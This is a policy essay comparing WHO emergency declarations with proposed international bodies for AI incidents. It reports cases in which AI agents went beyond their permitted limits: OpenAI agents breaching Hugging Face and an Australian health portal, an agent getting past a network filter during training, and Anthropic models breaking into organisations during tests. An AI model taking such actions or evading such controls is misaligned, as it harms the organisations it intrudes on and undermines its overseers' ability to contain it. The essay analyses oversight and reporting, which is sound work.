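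On 16 March 2011 the United States told its citizens within 80 kilometres of the Fukushima Daiichi plant to leave, though Japan had evacuated people only within 20. Fuel in the reactors melted within the first few days, but the operator did not acknowledge this until May. A notification can therefore meet its deadline without telling other countries what they most need to know.

### Two AI incidents in 2026

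Two AI incidents in 2026 are the only ones so far with a detailed public record of who knew what, and when. Neither was an emergency by the standards of Ebola or Fukushima.

| | Hugging Face | Australian government portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning sign inside OpenAI | 26 May | None made public |
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Victim notices by itself | During the attack | Never |
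| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face responded to the attack quickly, but identifying its source took longer. The company stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had also gone to the police, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it did not know who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their own tests. The next day they compared findings with Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably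 investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 26 May, 46 days before it, an internal team saw agents using the internet in ways the company had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same kind of test that later led to the attack. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led them to shut down a compromised internal system, but the tests resumed on 7 July. At the time, the company's incident response leaders did not grasp how significant the agents' actions were. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

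Like the first report from Guinea, these signals reached people who could have acted on them but misread them. Detection in the narrow sense had worked, but nobody with enough authority understood the signals.

The Australian case differed because the victim noticed nothing. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened files on a government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI discovered this by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. It waited another 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the total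 delay at 84 days.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

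The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Staff opened it about 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the national cyber agency that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Information Age quotes a text message from the minister's office suggesting that officials brief the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

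Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Such secrecy is understandable while engineers are repairing a system, but it also meant that other governments with similar portals heard nothing until 24 September.

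These may not be isolated cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended, and it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for others. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

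### Reporting deadlines for AI companies

Several rules now set deadlines for companies to report incidents, and there are proposals for shorter ones. The last column of this table applies each deadline to the Australian breach, counting from 12 August and assuming the rule had covered it.

| Rule | Status | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In effect since August 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 17 August |
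| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | 27 August |
| California's expert panel | Proposal | 48 hours | State authorities | 14 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities | 15 August |
| Ortega | Proposal | 24 hours | A government agency | 13 August |

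Any of these rules would have required a report two to four weeks before 10 September. But each deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so even the 24-hour rule would have left 56 of the 84 days of delay.

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can also reward companies for not looking. OpenAI had something to report because it ran an enormous search of its own records, and a competitor that never searched would not have missed any deadline. The EU code partly addresses this by committing companies to look for incidents as well as report them. It also starts the clock when a company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, and it accepts an incomplete first report. These provisions probably matter more than whether the limit is two days or five.

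The shortest deadline is in a proposal for American law, which would require companies to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them. Under the proposal, set out by Ortega (2025) in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a company would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody has been hurt, and a government agency could coordinate emergency containment. Ortega borrows these features from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also count near misses.

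Gaps in what the reporting rules cover are a bigger problem than speed. Ortega deals only with publicly released systems, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market, which may also exclude that model. A second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, so European officials could perhaps have demanded a report about it. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death or injury, or deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk, and neither incident clearly qualifies. The commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) treats the attack as evidence that governments need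 better requirements for sharing information.

Some worrying events would fit none of the categories. In the spring, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The company's leaders knew for weeks without disclosing it, and OpenAI later said it had not considered the episode a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, has no clear category for it.

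On 16 September OpenAI set its own targets, promising to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, even though they include the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these. The targets apply only to publication, though, and a company can tell a victim privately much sooner.

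None of the rules would have required anyone to tell Australia. Its government learns of a report made to the EU or California only if officials there pass it on. An international duty to notify would fill this gap. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting law, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

### Four designs tested against July 2026

No source tests the proposed institutions against these dates, so the estimates here are the author's own. They assume that each institution already existed, that the United States had joined it, and that American developers had 24 hours to tell their government after connecting an incident to their own systems. They also assume that the government then had another 24 hours to tell the international body. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so official notice would have arrived by 22 July. Some of the institutions could also have acted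 on Hugging Face's public statement of 16 July.

| Design | When it would have known | What it could have done | What would have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body that declares emergencies | 16 July, from the public statement | Ask governments to verify the report, warn other platforms | Perhaps earlier attribution; probably no declaration |
| Duties to notify and assist | 22 July | Pass on the details, find experts if a government asked | Very little, since OpenAI went public on 21 July |
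| Network of national authorities | 16 July, from the public statement | Ask each leading developer to check its own systems | Attribution up to three days earlier |
| Body that can order a halt | 22 July | Order OpenAI to shut the model down | Shutdown up to three days earlier |

All four would have learned of the attack after it was over. The network looks the most useful, because the main unanswered question between 16 and 20 July was whose agent was responsible. Staff at an AI safety institute who know the developers' security teams could have asked the leading companies on 17 July to search their records. OpenAI had kept evidence from its 5 July investigation, so it might have found the connection within a day or two and stopped its remaining tests sooner. It might also have searched only briefly and said its agent was not responsible.

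A declaring body could have made the same request through governments, with a 24-hour limit on replies. On 17 July, however, the American government's truthful answer would have been that it did not know. A declaration would have been hard to justify, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack and nobody could say whether the agents were still active elsewhere. That uncertainty supports having an intermediate alert of the kind some of WHO's experts wanted in January 2020.

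A halt order on 22 July would have come while OpenAI was already shutting the model down. The company reported that the main workloads were shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all related training and use on 25 July. An order might have sped this up, and it would have mattered much more if the company had refused to stop.

The results change if companies must also report near misses. The halting body might then have learned on 28 June of the previous day's alert, but it would probably have done nothing. OpenAI's own staff, with full access to the evidence, had just decided that the test could continue, and officials reading a summary would hardly have been more alarmed. The alert of 5 July was more serious and came six days before the attack. If the company had needed the body's permission to resume testing on 7 July, the body could have refused until someone explained what the agents had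 been doing. This is the one point at which an international power might well have prevented the attack, though a national regulator with the same power could have done so more easily.

Even that warning would barely have been early enough under a procedure as slow as WHO's, which can take five days to ask outside experts for advice. If the five days had started on 5 July, the request could have gone out on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

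The designs rank differently for the Australian breach. None of them would have brought it to light in July, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. On the same assumptions, the American government would have heard by 13 August and Australia by 14 August. The simple duty to notify does best here, because Australia needed only a message to an office where someone would see it. Services Australia closed the portal four days after its staff read the email, so at that pace the portal would have closed by about 18 August, four weeks sooner than it did. A declaration would have served no purpose, because officials rated the impact low and there was no continuing activity to halt.

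### Where the delay lies

With Ebola, the longest delay was in the decision: WHO knew of the outbreak for 138 days before it declared an emergency. The AI delays of 2026 came earlier in the process. In the Australian case, detection took 55 days and reporting took 29, and nobody outside the company could have shortened either without access to its records or a legal duty on it to report. In the Hugging Face case, the alarms sounded in time, but for 46 days the people who saw them did not treat them as warnings of something larger. Attribution took another week after the attack ended.

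Two incidents are a small sample, and both did limited damage. A failure that closed hospitals would be obvious within minutes, but identifying who was responsible might still take a long time. The US government formally blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack seven months after it happened. Responders could stop WannaCry without knowing who had sent it, but the surest way to stop an AI agent running on its developer's own servers may be to tell the developer, which requires knowing who the developer is.

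This breakdown of the delays suggests that declaring emergencies faster would not help much with incidents like these. More time could be saved by requiring companies to search for incidents and report near misses, including those involving unreleased models, and by giving every government a contact point that is staffed at night. An international body could then promptly ask developers whether an unexplained agent is theirs. Deciding whether to declare an emergency would again be the main delay in a slower crisis, such as a rogue agent that spreads over several weeks while governments argue about how serious it is. WHO's experience in 2014 and 2020 suggests that governments could lose a month or more that way.

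## Whether governments and companies act on emergency advice

Congo announced an outbreak of Bundibugyo, a rare type of Ebola, on 15 May 2026. WHO's Director-General declared an emergency two days later in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which had taken months in 2014. By mid-November Congo had recorded more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths. Both were rising about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

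The virus had a head start, because laboratories lost weeks testing for a more common type. But a prompt declaration also can't make anyone follow the advice that comes with it. WHO has declared nine emergencies under the International Health Regulations, and governments have responded very unevenly:

| Declared | Emergency | What governments and donors did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | About 20 countries restricted pork imports, although WHO said pork was safe |
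| May 2014 | Polio | Pakistan began requiring vaccination for departing travellers within a month, as WHO had asked |
| August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | 58 countries imposed substantial travel restrictions |
| February 2016 | Zika | The US president asked Congress for about $1.9 billion within weeks; Congress approved $1.1 billion in September |
| July 2019 | Ebola in eastern Congo | The World Bank announced up to $300 million a week later; Rwanda briefly closed its border |
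| January 2020 | COVID-19 | The United States barred most foreigners coming from China within days; nearly every country later restricted arrivals |
| July 2022 | Mpox | Rich countries vaccinated their own people; African countries received almost no vaccine |
| August 2024 | Mpox, mainly in central Africa | Donors promised money and vaccine, and the first large delivery reached Congo three weeks later |
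| May 2026 | Ebola in Congo and Uganda | Many countries restricted travel; donors had paid less than half of what they promised by November |

### Advice to keep borders open

In 2026 WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade. PAHO (2026), WHO's regional office for the Americas, said that such measures are "usually implemented out of fear and have no basis in science". Closures push people towards unmonitored informal crossings and make it harder for response teams to work.

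Governments imposed travel restrictions within days. The United States barred foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, then extended the ban to its own permanent residents. Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry on 19 May, and Canada barred residents of the same three countries for 90 days. MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* also lists governments that followed the advice more closely, including India and Kenya, which relied mostly on screening.

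Uganda both faced restrictions and imposed them. On 27 May it closed its border with Congo, with exceptions for cargo, aid and emergency teams (Muhumuza, 2026, *Uganda Closes Its Border With DR Congo*). Twelve days later, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in Kampala that other countries' restrictions on Uganda were unnecessary (allAfrica, 2026, *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*). He had already warned that restrictions could discourage countries from reporting cases openly (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). That is a serious risk because WHO depends on those reports.

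It is hard to show that Uganda was wrong to close the border. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and its outbreak officially ended on 27 August, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). WHO's emergency committee praised its rapid control of the virus. Uganda also used other measures against the outbreak, so nobody can say how much the closure helped. In October, two travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria. Uganda then barred people who had been in Congo from passing through, and made its returning citizens pay for 21 days of quarantine, according to ABC News' *Uganda tightens Ebola border controls* (2026).

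*Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) provides the best count of countries that went against such advice. It compared the travel rules of 187 countries with WHO's recommendations during the West African epidemic. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country, and 15 more imposed other substantial restrictions, for a total of 31%. The other 129 stayed closer to the advice, so it had more influence than its reputation suggests.

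A declaration may even provoke the bans that WHO advises against. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) argues that this happened in the 2014 emergency. The mechanism is plausible, because WHO tells governments that an outbreak is extraordinary and then asks them to stay calm. But infections were also rising steeply then, and governments might have closed their borders anyway. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes a similar tension in 2026 between the authority a declaration gives governments at home and the restraint it asks of them abroad.

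Travel bans can have some benefit. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) estimated that the closure of Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. In its model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from China had only a modest effect unless people also reduced transmission within their communities by about half.

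On this estimate, travel restrictions could give governments a few more weeks to prepare, but most wasted the time. The independent panel that reviewed the pandemic called February 2020 a lost month because too many governments waited to see what would happen. They had ignored the advice against travel bans, which was unpopular at home, and neglected the advice to prepare, which was expensive to follow and seemed premature.

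### Money and vaccines after a declaration

A declaration brings little money by itself, but WHO hopes it will persuade donors to give more. This seems to have happened in 2019, when the World Bank announced $300 million a week after the declaration. However, Ebola had reached Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border, three days before the declaration, and donors may have been reacting to that. In 2014 the World Bank promised $200 million four days before WHO declared an emergency.

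Measuring a declaration's effect properly would require comparing similar outbreaks with and without one. WHO declares emergencies only for the most alarming outbreaks, which would attract money anyway, and nine cases are too few to separate the declaration's effect statistically from that of the outbreak itself. The record shows only that promises often follow a declaration quickly, while payments and deliveries come more slowly.

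Access to vaccines differed sharply between the United States and Africa after WHO declared an emergency in July 2022 over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. The United States, which already had a vaccination programme, declared its own emergency twelve days later and gave more than a million doses. African countries, where the disease had circulated for decades, received almost none. After WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, the European Union sent Congo nearly 100,000 doses, which arrived on 5 September, and vaccination began a month later.

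In September 2024, WHO went beyond advice and formally approved one of the mpox vaccines, which made it easier for international agencies to buy doses. The same month, President Biden promised $500 million and a million doses, but his successor froze most foreign aid in January 2025. The emergency committee still unanimously advised continuing the emergency that February, according to WHO's *3rd meeting of IHR(2005) Emergency Committee regarding the upsurge of mpox 2024*.

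The gap was larger in 2026. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa's public health agency, said in November that donors had paid only $1.3 billion of the $2.9 billion they had promised for Ebola, according to Tuo Benessere's *Ebola in Congo, l'Oms conferma l'emergenza internazionale*. Some Congolese health workers had reportedly not been paid since August and had gone on strike.

Congo itself could not follow much of the advice. In August, WHO asked it to run the response from an emergency centre under its head of state, and to keep one national plan covering contact tracing, laboratory tests, treatment and safe burials (*Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Even a government that agreed with all of this could fail to carry it out. Muhumuza described residents attacking clinics, and about two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres. In late November, WHO (2026)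 issued updated recommendations that call for better security, which WHO cannot provide.

An AI emergency could produce the same kind of failure. A body might advise every hospital to check its systems for a compromised model and cancel the passwords the model had used. A country with few security engineers would probably want to comply, but would need more engineers rather than more advice.

### Why governments worked together in 2008 but not in 2020

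Financial authorities also acted without binding international orders in 2008, and their response was much better than the response to COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the two crises on their four conditions: shared harm, existing institutions, agreed facts and concentrated authority.

By their account, the pandemic response failed on each point. Governments argued about the origin of the virus and blamed one another, so they did not see it as a shared threat even though it endangered everyone. WHO was already weak when the pandemic began. Politics and misinformation undermined trust in experts, and governments competed for vaccines. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, while China imposed mandatory quarantines and mass screening.

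The table adds two imagined AI emergencies. Its first two columns follow Wilkinson and colleagues, and the last two are estimates.

| Condition | Finance, 2008 | COVID-19 | Worldwide AI outage | Rogue AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared harm | Banks failed in all the major economies | Harm everywhere, but governments blamed one another | Likely | Unlikely at first |
| Existing institutions | Central banks and finance ministries | WHO, without enforcement powers | Cloud companies, bank and health regulators | AI safety institutes, mostly without powers |
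| Agreed facts | Experts understood the contagion | Origin and expertise in dispute | Probably within hours or days | Possibly not for weeks |
| Concentrated authority | A few officials could act fast | Each government decided for itself | Partly, in the providers | In the developer, if it still has control |

The outage comes fairly close to 2008. For the rogue agent, the hardest condition to meet would probably be agreement on the facts. Private companies run most of the technical tests on AI models, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons to hide vulnerabilities. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI settled who was responsible by admitting that the agents were its own. If a developer denied that an agent was its own and its government backed the denial, other countries could spend weeks arguing about log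 files.

The four conditions come from a handful of cases and may not matter equally. In March 2020, while governments argued about blame for the pandemic and their health ministries quarrelled, their central banks, including the Federal Reserve, lent dollars across borders on a large scale. The central banks had their own money and authority, they had used the arrangement before, and the loans were low-risk for the lender. This suggests that capable institutions with their own tools matter more than agreement about what caused a crisis.

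Wilkinson and colleagues credit the technical skill of a new national cyber centre, and its informal contacts with companies, for Britain's response to the WannaCry attack. The attack changed little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that responses to narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate than responses to broad ones. Many AI emergencies would begin as narrow technical problems, so an early response led by engineers might succeed where a later one led by politicians would not.

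### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would digitally undress people in uploaded photographs. Just Security reported that Grok was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of children. Governments had unusually clear grounds to act, since sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere.

Governments began with demands and warnings. In early January, India told X, the social network that hosts Grok, to report what it had done to comply with the law. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying customers, which reduced the number of images but left the feature in place.

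Governments then used their legal powers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from producing such images in places where they were illegal. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later, and French investigators searched X's Paris offices in early February. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action.

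xAI made its main concession four days after the first national ban. Several governments were pressing it at once, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. The company changed its product according to where the images were illegal, though it could have applied the same rule everywhere. Just Security interprets this as a failure of coordination, because no country could act for the others.

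That is partly right, since a shared warning might have brought the bans forward by a week. But governments with no applicable law had nothing to coordinate, and an international recommendation would not have given them such a law. The company met its legal obligations country by country, and a recommendation would not have added any.

### Pauses that companies chose themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic reacted differently to their own accidents in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August.

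Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that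 OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses weaken the case for giving an outside body the power to order a halt, at least in accidents like these. Both companies voluntarily stopped work that an international body could hardly have identified from outside. OpenAI's September pause went further than most governments would have been willing to demand. The companies also had selfish reasons to act, since an agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and political pressure.

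The timing is less reassuring, because each pause came after an agent had already broken out of its limits. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had let its tests resume two days after shutting down a compromised internal system. It allowed its largest run to start on 28 August, and 23 days later another agent got past its controls. The later incident may have had nothing to do with that run, but in both cases the company alone had decided that it was safe to continue.

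That is an argument for giving outsiders a say in when work resumes. A company that has just had an accident has a strong reason to stop, but it loses more by waiting as the weeks pass and its rivals keep working. Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its pause that summer covered particular tests and training environments, so it lost far less than it would have by stopping development altogether.

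None of these cases shows what a company would do if it thought its model was safe and everyone else disagreed, because both companies accepted that something had gone wrong. xAI, which faced much public criticism but was selling a feature that customers wanted, conceded only what the law required.

### When advice is enough

Non-binding advice works best when recipients can follow it and would gain by doing so. Pakistan vaccinated its travellers in 2014 partly because other countries might otherwise have turned them away. Oil-importing countries release emergency stocks together because they all want lower prices. Advice usually fails when following it would leave a government's own voters feeling exposed, or would require the government to pay for benefits that mostly go to foreigners. It also fails when the recipient lacks the means, as in Congo.

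In an AI emergency, governments and companies in countries with enough engineers would probably follow advice to install a patch, cancel stolen passwords or look for signs of an intrusion, because each victim that did so would benefit immediately. Governments would often ignore advice not to block foreign models, for much the same reasons they ignore advice to keep borders open. A government that has just learned of a dangerous foreign model has little to gain from appearing relaxed about it, especially if a local competitor would welcome a ban.

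A recommendation that the United States or China stop one of its own companies would be the hardest to follow, but other countries could make refusal more expensive. The Grok episode suggests that companies pay attention to bans in the countries where they sell. Governments could pass laws in advance that let them suspend a model when an international body recommends it, subject to review by their own courts. Nonbinding international advice would then have legal consequences in each of those markets, and a company would have to weigh a halt against losing customers in perhaps thirty countries. This would put little pressure on a company over an unreleased model, such as the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

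## Who should hold the power to declare, and what limits it

If national laws let governments suspend an AI model whenever an international body recommends it, whoever makes the recommendation has real power, even though it isn't binding. WHO's Director-General was in a similar position in 2009, when twenty-two European governments had vaccine contracts that depended on WHO declaring an influenza pandemic. WHO declared one that June, and eleven of the contracts took effect directly (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014, *WHO decides on the exception?*). Governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine that they never used, and WHO lost some of its freedom to act in the dispute that followed.

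### Why some emergency powers last

Political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen compares episodes like this in his 2019 book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*. He asks why international bodies that go beyond their normal authority in a crisis sometimes keep the new powers, which he calls a ratchet, and sometimes lose them, which he calls a rollback. In his account, those who gained from the powers later argue for keeping them, those who lost argue for removing them, and the side that outsiders find more convincing tends to win. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, his summary of the book on E-International Relations, he writes that a power is easier to defend if the threat still seems serious and the measures visibly worked, and harder to defend if the measures overrode widely recognised individual rights.

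WHO's response to SARS led to a lasting expansion of its powers. SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002 and reached about thirty countries. The health regulations of the time covered only a few named diseases, such as cholera and plague, and let WHO make recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak. In April 2003 WHO issued travel warnings for the worst-affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada, although nobody had given it the power to do so. It also publicly criticised the Chinese government for suppressing information. The affected governments protested but worked to meet WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings. Health workers contained SARS within months, with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and in 2005 governments wrote much of what WHO had done into the new International Health Regulations.

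During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, WHO kept the names of its expert committee members secret, except for the chair's, to shield them from outside pressure. In early May it removed from its website a statement that a pandemic causes enormous numbers of deaths, and five weeks later it declared a pandemic. Most cases turned out to be mild. When WHO published the names in August 2010, critics pointed out that many members had close ties to companies that had profited. A review "found no evidence of malfeasance", CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* reported, but concluded that the secrecy had fed suspicion. WHO then accepted stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

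After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council greatly expanded its terrorist sanctions list, which required every country to freeze the assets of the people on it. The Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, that October. He could not see the evidence against him or appeal to any court. In September 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that froze his assets, because they denied him a hearing and effective review by a court. The judges claimed no authority over the Security Council, but the Council could no longer count on Europe to enforce its list. In 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, anyone the ombudsperson recommends for removal leaves the list after 60 days unless the committee in charge agrees unanimously to keep them or refers the case to the Council. Kadi came off the list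 in 2012.

Another of the Council's innovations, in effect legislating for the world, survived. In 2001 it ordered all states to criminalise support for terrorism, and in 2004 it used the same method to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Some governments objected, but these orders restricted states rather than named individuals, and fear of terrorism was still high. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their support alone can't explain why the two fared differently.

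In a review of the book, *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, Vabulas (2020) objects that some ratchets may simply be reforms. The SARS case supports this objection, because officials had been discussing new health regulations since the mid-1990s and governments approved the result openly. Vabulas also suspects that the consent of the most powerful states is what really matters. The two Security Council cases can't settle that, since the great powers were mostly on the same side in both. An AI body would probably face opposition from the United States, and these cases offer little guidance on what would happen then.

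Kreuder-Sonnen's reasoning suggests that if governments created emergency powers over AI, the powers would last. Fear of AI may not end the way an epidemic does, and a halt restricts companies more than individuals. Developers could challenge the powers in court, though, with far more money for lawyers than Kadi had. Vabulas is also right to worry about small extensions that nobody bothers to fight, such as a thirty-day limit on training that a council renews every month.

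### False alarms and missed emergencies

An emergency body can raise a false alarm, or it can declare an emergency too late to help much. Critics said Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General from 2007 to 2017, overreacted to swine flu in 2009, and they faulted her for taking months to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

People who had been through the swine flu inquiries might naturally hesitate the next time, though there is little evidence of a direct link. Changes to WHO's procedures after 2009 may have mattered as much. In 2014 its staff gave Ebola the middle grade on a new internal scale, which let WHO send more help without alarming Guinea's trading partners.

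Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe an "emergency trap", in which officials who have emergency powers find it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency. In June 2014, the month their article came out, WHO staff were instead arguing against declaring an emergency over Ebola. Officials who remember the last crisis may therefore overreact or underreact to the next one, depending on what people blamed them for.

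After Ebola, WHO quickly declared an emergency over Zika, a virus linked to birth defects, in February 2016. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read 66 committee statements about nine health events and found that the first Zika statement mentioned neither the risk of international spread nor the need for a coordinated response, although both are part of the definition of an emergency. Later that year a committee advised against declaring an emergency over yellow fever, even though it reported a risk to other countries and a need for more international support. The yellow fever decision doesn't fit the explanation that WHO was overcorrecting after Ebola.

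The two errors also don't get equal blame. Researchers later estimated that swine flu killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, hundreds of times more than SARS. Yet SARS is remembered as WHO's success and swine flu as its overreaction. About one in ten SARS patients died, so people could imagine the toll if it had spread widely, whereas swine flu did spread widely and most people who caught it recovered.

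A successful AI halt would be harder to defend than the response to SARS, because nobody would know how much harm the model would have done. The body could ask an AI safety institute to test the halted model on isolated computers and publish the results. The tests would show whether the model had the dangerous abilities people feared, though not whether it would have used them.

### One official, a committee, a vote or a number

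Who holds the power to declare affects which mistake is more likely. A single official can act quickly and can't shift the blame to colleagues. In July 2022, WHO's committee on mpox split nine to six against an emergency, and Director-General Tedros declared one anyway. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) notes that no Director-General had done this before. But a single official can also cause a delay, as Director-General Chan did by not convening a committee on Ebola until August 2014.

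Expert committees seem prone to missing emergencies, because members can always ask for more data. The COVID-19 committee's first meeting was one example. During the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the committee did not recommend declaring an emergency until its fourth meeting, more than 11 months after the outbreak began, although at its third it had called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that the disease had reached Uganda. Mullen and colleagues recommend that committees include legal experts and address each criterion in turn, with evidence.

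A vote of member states would probably miss even more emergencies, since governments also consider how a declaration could hurt them. EU governments did not declare a financial emergency even in March 2020. But governments that vote to declare an emergency will find it harder to ignore the advice that follows.

A numerical trigger takes the decision away from anyone who could be lobbied, but someone has to choose the right threshold years in advance. In 2017 the World Bank arranged insurance that would pay poor countries when an epidemic passed set thresholds. For Ebola, it required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak in Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020 but barely spread to Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing for it.

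### Political influence on WHO's decisions

The leaked WHO emails about Ebola are the best evidence of political influence. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* reports that officials had diplomatic and economic worries and also feared disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. A memo to Chan on 10 June 2014 warned that even convening a committee could be seen as a "hostile act". WHO replied that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*.

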